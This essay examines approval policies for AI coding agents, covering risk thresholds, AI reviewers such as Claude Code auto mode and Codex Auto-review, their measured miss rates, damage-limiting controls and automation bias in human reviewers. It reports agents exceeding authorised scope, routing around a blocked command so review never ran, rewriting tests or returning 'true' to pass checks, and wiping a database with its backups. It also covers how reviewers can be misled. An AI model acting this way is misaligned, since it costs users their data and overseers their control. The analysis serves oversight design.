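Now suppose the agent proposes to keep the live database's backups for seven days instead of 90. Editing this setting deletes nothing, and an engineer can change the number back in a minute, so the policy requires only a notification. But that night the storage service will delete every backup more than a week old. If the first rule covered any action that "deletes data or causes its deletion", this edit would need approval. The broader wording is safer but harder to automate. A program can easily detect a delete command, but to apply the broader rule it also needs information about what the storage service does when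 the setting changes.

### Small steps that add up

Critics of thresholds point out that a rule that judges each action separately can miss their combined effect. Under the shop's original policy, the agent could, without approval, remove a test of the tax report on Monday, shorten the backup period on Tuesday and deploy code that no longer uses the orders column on Wednesday. When it asks to delete the column on Thursday, the reviewer sees that no code uses the column and that all the tests pass, but does not know that the relevant test and most of the backups are gone.

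The execution history that AWS recommends attaching to each request partly solves the problem. It helps if it goes back to Monday and the reviewer reads it, but no one receives it if every step stays below the threshold. Alternatively, a person can approve the whole plan and require the agent to follow it. The University of North Dakota's *IT Change Management Practice* applies this rule to staff, who may make only the changes listed in an approved request and can lose their privileges if they go further. An agent that discovers something unexpected would have to request a new approval, which takes time but alerts a person to the discovery.

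Limits on totals work well where the harm can be counted. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, where the human resources director caps the total bank transfer before each monthly run. Splitting a payment into smaller ones doesn't get around the cap. The shop could similarly limit how many records the agent deletes in a day, but it has no obvious unit for counting weakened tests and shortened backups.

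Standing approvals make accumulation easier because one decision covers many later actions. AWS recommends making each approval revocable and limiting it to a specific command or resource, rather than approving every future action of a given type. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires when the session ends, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project.

A company can't simply forbid small steps, because they make each change safer. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. But smaller changes are also more likely to fall below the review threshold.

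### Pressure to lower the class

The other main objection is that types of change tend to be moved into lower risk classes over time. Each move saves requesters a wait every time, while any harm may come years later and affect another team. Each uneventful run also makes less review seem justified. Some official advice encourages the shift. AWS's *Define change management fulfillment process* recommends that companies review their categories and try to move any normal change into the automated standard class. Lowering a class can take very little effort. The code review product Greptile has a setting for the highest risk level that its AI may approve, although it never auto-approves critical changes.

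People in a hurry may also use the emergency route. VCU and the University of North Dakota warn against misusing it. The FCA found that emergency changes made up 3–5% of changes overall but almost 20% at some firms. Misuse is one possible reason, but the FCA found a link to ageing technology, which can produce more genuine emergencies.

Defenders of thresholds reply that a company can control changes to the policy as strictly as changes to production. Stark describes a rule at the software company Ona that requires the head of product design and engineering to approve any change to the auto-approval criteria or the AI reviewer's instructions. Replacing the model also counts as a material change to the policy. The rule prevents a team from quietly lowering its own threshold, but it doesn't help if the approver is under the same pressure to deliver.

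A company can also decide in advance when it would abandon the policy. Before letting low-risk changes skip review, Vercel decided to end the experiment if reverts exceeded 5.1% of changes (three times the usual rate), deployment rollbacks tripled, or the team came to oppose it. Limits like these would reveal a rise in ordinary faults but, like DORA's failure rate, could easily miss a rare disaster.

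Regular audits of auto-approved changes, like those at Dayos, can find errors before they cause an incident, but serious errors are hard to catch by sampling. In the earlier example of a company with a good risk score, 40 of the 9,000 changes that nobody reviewed were harmful. A random sample of 200 of those changes would contain fewer than one harmful change on average. Checking the sample at half an hour per change would take 100 hours, a fifth of the reviewers' time for the month.

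## The case for a second AI model as the reviewer

People auditing auto-approved changes soon run out of time, but a model can check every action before it runs. Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that a separate model judges routine actions more reliably than a developer clicking through approval prompts.

The argument for using a second model as the reviewer starts from what developers do when permission prompts become a nuisance. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow anything run through Python or a similar language, which amounts to allowing almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed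 every command beginning with "python".

The companies therefore compare the second model's decisions with those people actually make when prompted for approval. The model did far better in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, where auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%.

Trębacz and colleagues also argue that an agent trained to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval gate as one more obstacle, whereas a reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Giving these roles to separate models applies the accounting principle of separation of duties.

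### How auto mode reviews an action

Suppose the shop's engineer tells Claude Code to "clean up the orders table", and the agent prepares a command that deletes the column from the live database.

Claude Code applies the engineer's permission rules first, but auto mode ignores very broad ones, such as a rule allowing all Python commands, because they would let dangerous commands skip review. The database command is neither read-only nor an edit in the working directory, so if no narrower rule matches it, it goes to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

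The classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. First, a model instructed to err towards blocking gives a quick yes-or-no answer. If the answer is to block, the model reasons through the action and decides again. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the output because a file or web page may contain malicious instructions.

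The default rules block production migrations, and the engineer's vague request doesn't name this deletion, so the classifier should block it. Claude Code then gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. The agent might write the deletion as a script and put it in a pull request. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code returns to manual prompts until the engineer approves the prompted action.

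The engineer can usually clear a block sooner by naming the action and what makes it dangerous, for example by telling the agent to drop that column from the live database. This instruction gives the classifier good evidence that the engineer wants the deletion, but no evidence that the engineer is right that the column is unused.

### How Auto-review handles a request

Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent works inside it without review and submits an escalation request when it needs access beyond it, for instance to reach the live database over the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex sends this request to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user. The reviewer reads the request and a shortened transcript, which usually includes the output of relevant commands. It can also run its own read-only checks but rarely does. OpenAI (2026), describing its internal use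 of Codex, says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them.

When the reviewer refuses an action, it gives a rationale, which Codex passes to the main agent with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer alternative, or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer examines the retry too and can refuse it again.

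The two reviewers work from different information. If an agent lists the jobs on a shared cluster and cancels number 4812, Codex's reviewer may be able to see from the list whose job that was, while Claude Code's reviewer has only the number. But any malicious text in the list also reaches Codex's reviewer.

### What the companies' error rates measure

Of the 720 actions that needed approval in OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000, the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials. After the other three it stopped to ask, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

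An approval rate of 99% shows that the reviewer rarely gets in the way, but it is little evidence of safety. The reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions, which is the right result if only those seven were harmful, but if 70 were harmful, it let at least 63 through. A program that denied seven actions at random would have the same approval rate. Trębacz and colleagues also measured a 99.1% approval rate on requests from March 2026 that users had approved, but agreement with users isn't much reassurance if they approve requests without reading them.

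Recall, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer denies, is a better measure of safety. Auto-review's recall was 90.3% on synthetic examples of overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. The examples covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous ones, so nobody knows whether real cases would be easier or harder to recognise. The figure also excludes actions that stay in the sandbox, which the reviewer never examines.

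Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real overeager actions, and the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared branch.

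Anthropic could have missed fewer overeager actions by using only the quick first stage, which missed 6.6% of them but would also have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. Adding the second stage cut those mistaken blocks from about 850 to about 40, or 0.4%, but raised the misses to 17%. The number of dangerous actions that get through therefore depends partly on a decision about how much interruption users will put up with.

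### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, using a ten-point scale, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database rates a 7. Anthropic found harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher under manual approval at every other severity level tested.

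These rates cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 caused serious harm and were flagged. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Differences in flagging could also hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions needed to check this.

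Users also chose their own mode. Developers who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves will do their riskiest work under manual approval. This would raise the rate of serious harm in that mode even if they reviewed well.

Grading by a model probably favours auto mode. If the classifier allows an action because it reads too much into the user's request, a similar model grading the session may make the same mistake and count the harm as requested. Harm that a person approved in manual mode has not been through the classifier's check, and a model may easily recognise it. A sample of sessions graded by people who didn't know the mode would show how much the grading favours auto mode. The 6.3% and 2.4% are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they can't establish how much safer it is, or even that the mode caused the difference.

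### Requests that leave the limits unstated

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI review on harder cases. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to cancel "the stale jobs" on a shared cluster. Its auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised.

Many of these actions never reached the classifier, which was part of the problem. For example, if the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent edited the file that listed them, and auto mode allows most edits in the working directory. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the actions it did review. Ji and colleagues caution that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

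In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Codex, Qwen Code and newer versions of Claude Code on the same 128 tasks. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. These samples are small, and each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, so the results don't rank the two products.

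Yang and colleagues looked at why the reviewers had failed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Under the answer key, for instance, the agent might be allowed to delete only the user's own files, even though the request had never mentioned ownership. A careful person with the same information would have had to guess too, or ask. The 81% comes from the same tasks, so it also seems less damning.

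When the researchers added to each request a sentence specifying what the agent was allowed to act on, both kinds of error fell sharply. The table compares these results with the companies' own.

| Test | Reviewer | Harmful or out-of-scope actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions; ordinary employee actions | Auto mode | 17% | 0.4% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Auto-review | 9.7% | Not given |
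| Ambiguous requests, April | Auto mode | 81% | 20% |
| Ambiguous requests, November | Auto mode | 54% | 37% |
| Ambiguous requests, November | Auto-review | 93% | 10% |
| Same actions, with limits stated | Auto mode | 8% | 2% |
| Same actions, with limits stated | Auto-review | 20–26% | 3% |

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct, while an engineer who doesn't know about the tax report can't write a limit that protects it.

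Some errors remained even with the limits stated. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and it approved 16 of them. The reason it gave was usually that the action was small or reversible. A company that wants its limits enforced would need a policy under which low impact can't make up for missing permission.

### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

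Two models from the same company, trained in similar ways, may well miss the same errors. In Claude Code, the reviewer may even be the model doing the work, because Anthropic generally falls back on that model when the usual classifier model is unavailable.

A better model helps only if it has the evidence it needs to judge. In OpenAI's own tests, more powerful reviewers were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions. But better reasoning could not supply the rule that was missing in Codex's ambiguous cases. When Yang and colleagues gave those cases to a stronger OpenAI model, it approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the usual reviewer in the same test.

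The evidence may also be in a file that the reviewer doesn't read. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command for removing temporary build files. The command follows instructions stored in the project, so it clears the build folder in one project and wipes the source code in another. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. With auto mode switched on, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result shows a weakness of judging commands by their text but doesn't measure the performance of Anthropic's own classifier.

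The proposed remedy is to run the command first in an isolated copy of the workspace and give the reviewer a report of what changed. With the same agent and the same reviewing model, harm fell to 6.9%, and the reviewer blocked only 2% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. The method works for effects that stay inside the copy. The copy has no connection to the shop's live database, so a trial run could show that the command tried to reach the database, but not how deleting the column would affect the tax report.

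Giving a reviewer more information can also remove a safeguard. Yang and colleagues found that, once the limits were explicit, showing reviewers the output of earlier commands cut their misses from 9% to 2%. Anthropic withholds this output from its classifier to keep out malicious instructions. In its own tests, adding both the output and the agent's explanations made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because the agent's framing influenced its judgment.

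### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans.

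By late November, auto mode was the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider, if the user had a recent version and a supported model. People who had already chosen another mode could keep it, and administrators could turn auto mode off. Automated runs with no mode set and sessions under Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still started in Manual mode.

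Automated review has also spread to pull requests. Meta's PyTorch project now lets an AI reviewer approve some of its maintainers' code, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the Anthropic team tries to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents.

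Both companies gain from fewer prompts, because an agent that can work unattended for hours is more attractive to customers and does more paid work. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by saying that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, although busy developers may simply be more likely to adopt it. Anthropic also designed the studies in which auto mode did better than people. This is a reason to want outside replication, but not to dismiss the results, since the company also published the unflattering 17%. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

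The companies don't claim that a second model makes agents safe. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it isn't meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or cause harm inside the sandbox. Anthropic concedes that for someone who actually checks every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

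Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes production changes themselves is also hard to follow by default, because auto mode removes the prompt that would alert them to a change. An engineer can write a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands, but the rule checks only the text of the command. If a team requires a prompt for its database tool and the agent deletes a column from inside a Python script instead, the rule doesn't apply and only the classifier reviews the change.

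## The case for limiting damage instead of approving in advance

If the shop's agent connects to the live database through an account that cannot delete columns, the database rejects the deletion even when the command is inside a Python script, and nobody has to notice or judge the command. Supporters of the fourth position want most of a company's safety to come from controls like this, which limit what a change can do or how long its damage lasts. People decide once what the agent may access, instead of judging every change.

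Some of these controls also help with problems that code changes did not cause. According to *AI is approving our pull requests*, by the customer-service software company Intercom, most of the company's largest outages came from infrastructure faults, unexpected customer behaviour and failures at other companies, not from changes to its product code. Intercom would have needed ways to recover from these outages even if it had reviewed every pull request perfectly.

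### Limiting what a change can do

Narrow permissions give an agent only the access its task requires. To prepare the column's removal, the shop's agent needs to read the code and the structure of the table, but it doesn't need to alter the live table. The limit fails if the agent can find a password on the same machine that grants broader access. Narrow permissions also don't prevent foolish uses of the access they grant, so an agent that may update prices can set them all to zero.

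An isolated environment lets the agent make mistakes on a copy of the application. At OpenAI, Lopopolo's team has Codex start a separate copy for each change, with its own logs and performance measurements. Codex uses the copy to reproduce a bug and check the fix, then discards the copy. Automated tests add a check that doesn't weaken with repetition. The team also wrote rules that reject any code connecting parts of the application that should stay separate.

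With a staged release, engineers give the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stop if errors rise. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders an hour. A change that breaks the checkout completely would lose ten orders an hour at the 1% stage, and engineers would probably see the problem within minutes. But a fault that affects one order in 100 would spoil only about one every ten hours at that stage, which is easy to miss. Staged release also can't protect anything that all users share. The shop has one orders table, so it can't delete the column for only 1% of its customers.

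### Undoing a change

In automatic rollback, a monitoring program tracks measures such as the error rate and reinstalls the previous version if they cross a limit. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends this as the default and advises teams to test rollback every quarter, because otherwise they may discover during an incident that it is broken. AWS intends automatic rollback for changes that have already passed validation, not as a replacement for validation.

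A person or program also has to identify which change to undo. *I Built the Factory* (paddo, 2026) describes a system of 30 services in which agents wrote most of the changes. When a deployment caused a short outage, nothing linked the outage to the deployment until someone investigated.

Rollback restores code but not data, so deletions need a different safeguard. The shop can rename the orders column so that programs no longer find it, then delete it after a waiting period. A program that still needs the column will fail, and an engineer can restore the old name in seconds. The waiting period has to be longer than the gap between uses. The monthly tax report might not run within two weeks, but it would run within 35 days and reveal the problem, provided that someone notices the failure. Neither period is long enough for a report that runs once a year.

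Backups are the last resort. They are safest in a separate account whose password the agent doesn't have, with a setting that prevents anyone from deleting them before a fixed date. An agent that can reach a database and its backups with the same password can destroy both, as one did at the software company PocketOS in 2026. Restoring a backup still loses any data added after it was made, such as orders placed since the previous night.

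### Teams that merge code nobody has read

Merging an agent's work without human review is fairly common. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and June 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). It found no human reviewer on GitHub for 44.3% of them, although people may have read some without leaving a review. Giving up human reading as a policy is much rarer, and PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* notes that only a few companies have publicly described doing so. At PostHog, agents write about 70% of pull requests, and people skim at least 80% of those.

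The OpenAI product that Lopopolo describes is the best-known case. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex for five months and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The resulting product had about a million lines of code, and hundreds of people inside the company have used it. Engineers may review pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, has other agents review it, and revises it until they approve it.

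That loop needed tuning, Lopopolo said in the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. At first the agent that wrote the code tried to act on every review comment, and some changes never settled. The team then told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging and allowed the writing agent to postpone or reject their suggestions. Engineers now read code mostly after the merge, sampling it to see where the agents struggle. They also turn failures into rules. For example, when a missing time limit on a network call set off an alert, Lopopolo could have Codex add the limit and update the team's documentation to require one on every such call.

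According to the same interview, a person at OpenAI still starts each release and must approve a smoke test, a quick check that the main functions work, before the app goes to users. Lopopolo also agreed that the product isn't infrastructure that must almost never fail. The case therefore supports merging without approval, but provides little evidence about letting agents change a live system without it. Lopopolo gives figures for output and use but not for incidents, and doesn't yet know whether the code will stay coherent over several years.

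StrongDM, a company that controls access to other firms' systems, went further. Its three-person AI team has a rule that people must neither write nor review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The team soon found that agents could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

StrongDM's answer was to write "scenarios", descriptions of what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often store them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results. The team then calculates "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. The team built working imitations of products such as Slack, Jira and the login service Okta so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching live services. Willison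 (*How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, 2026) explains that coding agents built these too, from the services' public documentation, and used the services' published client software to check their behavior.

McCarthy gives no figures for defects or incidents, so outsiders can't tell how well this works. Software with a satisfaction score of 99% could also have a serious flaw if the remaining 1% included a scenario in which a dismissed employee kept access to the company's files. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the replica it ran against, which makes it hard to trace responsibility for a failure. One could reply that the company should answer for the software because it chose to release it, but holding the company responsible doesn't help anyone find the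 error.

Intercom offers better evidence, though for a milder policy. An AI reviewer there approves about 19% of pull requests without a person. It refuses large ones, which pushes engineers towards small changes that are easy to undo. Merged code reaches production in 12 minutes on average, and the engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to roll it back. Over nine months, downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Most pull requests still had a human reviewer, so the result is better evidence for small, frequent releases than for abandoning human review.

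HumanLayer, which helps companies use coding agents on complex software, tried the stricter policy of not reading its code, then gave it up. Horthy (2026) reports in *Harness Engineering is not Enough* that the policy began in July 2025. Eventually something broke that the agents couldn't fix, however carefully people prompted them. With the site down, Horthy had to search for the fault in code that nobody had read for months. HumanLayer now reviews code again. People agree on the design of larger changes before an agent starts, while small changes still go straight to the agent.

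Horthy argues that training rewards models for passing tests rather than for keeping code easy to change, because the problems caused by a bad design appear only months later. Models have improved since 2025, but Horthy concedes that no good benchmark can show whether they have become better at keeping code easy to change. The outage also exposes a weakness in relying on recovery. Rollback works when one recent change caused the fault, but when a problem has built up over hundreds of changes, there is no single version to go back to.

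### Delay against recovery

The economic argument is that approval delays every change, while only a few need correcting. Phamous and colleagues report that Vercel cut its average merge time by about 18 hours when it let low-risk changes skip human review.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and approval delays each one by 18 hours. If each hour of delay costs $5 and each review takes $20 of a colleague's time, approval costs $110 per change, or $110,000 a month. Suppose also that 2% of changes are faulty, that reviewers would stop half of those, and that each fault that gets through costs $2,000 before the company rolls it back. With approval, 10 faults get through and cost $20,000, which brings the total to $130,000. Without approval, all 20 get through and cost $40,000, so the company saves $90,000 a month by not requiring approval.

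The conclusion holds even if faults rise sharply. Slides from Horthy's talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), cite data from the analytics company Faros AI in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% with high AI adoption. That rise would take the invented company's fault rate from 2% to about 7%, still below the 11% above which approving every change would be worthwhile.

The answer changes if a single change can cause an irreversible loss. Suppose one change in 100,000 permanently destroys data, at a cost of $50 million. The company should expect this about once every eight years, an average of $500,000 a month. Only 50 changes a month are capable of destroying data, and reviewers would again stop half of the ones that would destroy it. Delayed deletion and separate backups would save the data nine times out of ten.

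| Policy | Approval | Rollbacks | Permanent loss | Average monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | $110,000 | $20,000 | $250,000 | $380,000 |
| Approve nothing | $0 | $40,000 | $500,000 | $540,000 |
| Approve only the 50 dangerous changes | $5,500 | $39,000 | $250,000 | $294,500 |
| Approve nothing, but delay deletions and keep separate backups | $0 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |

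Approving nothing was $90,000 a month cheaper than approving everything, but is now $160,000 more expensive. Delayed deletion and separate backups make it the cheapest policy in the table, excluding storage costs, but only because they make most permanent losses recoverable. Also approving the 50 dangerous changes would reduce the total further, to $69,500, assuming the company can identify them.

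Monthly averages also understate the danger to a company that couldn't survive a $50 million loss. Over five years, the chance of at least one such loss is about 45% if the company requires no approvals, 26% if it requires approval for every change, and 6% if it relies on delayed deletion and backups.

### Harm that rollback cannot repair

Backups can't undo a data leak. The shop can cancel a leaked password, but it can't retrieve its customers' home addresses once strangers have copied them. Supporters of damage limits reply that an agent should work with invented customers and have no connection through which real data could leave. This is sound advice for most programming, but it is less useful when the agent has to find out why one customer's parcels keep getting lost, because that task may require the real address. The shop then has to decide beforehand what the agent may read and where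 it may send it.

Tests have a different limitation because they check only what someone thought to test. If nobody has written a test for the tax report, the change that removes the column passes. Staged release partly addresses this, because real customers do things no tester predicted. But engineers notice only the failures they measure, and a tax report with the wrong total may not produce an error message.

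Damage that appears slowly is even harder to limit. Suppose a change makes the shop record sales tax one cent too low on some orders. The checkout works, the staged release goes smoothly, and an accountant finds the discrepancy at the end of the quarter. Rolling back the code prevents new errors but leaves three months of wrong records, and restoring the database from before the change would erase all the genuine orders placed since. The shop could prepare by keeping a log of the original transactions that can't be altered, from which engineers could recalculate the tax, and by having a separate program check a sample of orders every day. Both precautions require someone to have foreseen this kind of error.

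In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) expects failures in code that no one has read to be "quiet and late", and would let agents work unattended only where a check is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake. One example is a nightly job that fixes a single known flaw and opens one small pull request. Osmani would keep people reviewing changes to login systems, billing and the interfaces that outside customers build on, where a mistake could spread widely before any test revealed it.

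## Whether people catch errors in automated advice

Osmani would keep people reviewing changes to login systems and billing, where a mistake could spread before any test revealed it. Review helps only if the reviewers notice the mistake, and they often read an agent's work alongside the agent's explanation of why it is correct. Psychologists have tested how well people catch a machine's errors in that position, first in flight simulators, then in hospitals and more recently with programmers.

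### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator watched for faults. Companies had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, yet expected the operator to notice when the computer went wrong.

People miss errors partly because their attention lapses. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer can tick "I have checked the dependencies" on a pull request without having paid attention to them.

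Operators who only monitor the plant also know less about it than those who run it by hand. Manual operators knew the plant's state because their own recent decisions had produced it, and some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to learn it. Similarly, an engineer who writes a database change by hand has a reason to learn which programs use the affected column. A reviewer of an agent's change has to find this out from scratch or trust the agent's account. If the agent has also considered more factors than the reviewer can follow, the reviewer can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

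Bainbridge also expected skills to fade. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes possible evidence of this from four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced an AI detection aid, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the aid. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

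### Missed events and wrong instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared 80 students in a flight simulator, some with an automated aid and others with only their instruments. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for six more. According to Skitka's NASA report, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

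Yet the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Total errors are a reasonable way to judge the aid when the errors are ordinary. But the harm was concentrated in the few events that the aid got wrong, so the total is a poor measure if those events include the deletion of a production database.

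The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

People might follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they see it but trust the machine more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with another 70 students, who read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students were also told how reliable each source was. They showed no overall preference for the computer and usually chose the more reliable source. This suggests that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the contrary evidence.

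If so, an approval screen should show contrary evidence next to the request rather than behind a link. A reviewer's assurance that they looked may also be unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots in a simulator sometimes remembered seeing expected readings that had never appeared.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review attributes both kinds of error to how people allocate their attention. In the experiments it covers, people who only had to monitor the automated system caught its failures fairly well, but people who also had manual tasks missed many more. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are at the end of a shift. All of these conditions apply to a developer who reviews a reliable agent's work late in the day, between other tasks.

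The size of the effect varies widely. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies, many of them in health care. Its pooled estimate, from the studies with suitable data, was that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. If doctors would misjudge 40 of 100 hard cases unaided, wrong advice would raise that to about 50, a much smaller effect than the one in the flight simulator. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, which implies that they caught it in the rest.

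### When errors are rare

Reviewers might miss a harmful change because of the low-prevalence effect as well as automation bias. The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, with no machine advising them. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

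This could happen because people become worse at telling targets from clutter, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. In later experiments (*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, 2007), Wolfe and colleagues found mainly the second effect. Someone who has seen 99 harmless pictures in a row can still recognise a tool, but is quicker to dismiss an unclear shape.

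Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

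Reviewers at the hypothetical company described earlier are in much the same position, since only 100 of its 10,000 changes are harmful. Supporters of a review threshold can therefore argue that, besides saving time, it makes harmful changes less rare among those people review. With the company's good risk score, reviewers see 1,000 changes, of which 60 are harmful, so the harmful share rises from 1% to 6%.

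An automated reviewer can make human reviewers less likely to catch the harmful changes that reach them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes are harmful, and the automated reviewer blocks 90 of those and passes everything else to people. They now see ten harmful changes among 9,910, or about one in 1,000, instead of one in 100. The company is safer because of the 90 blocked changes, but its human reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining ten. The company therefore can't calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of the two checks as if they were independent.

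### Doctors with wrong advice from AI

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
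|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

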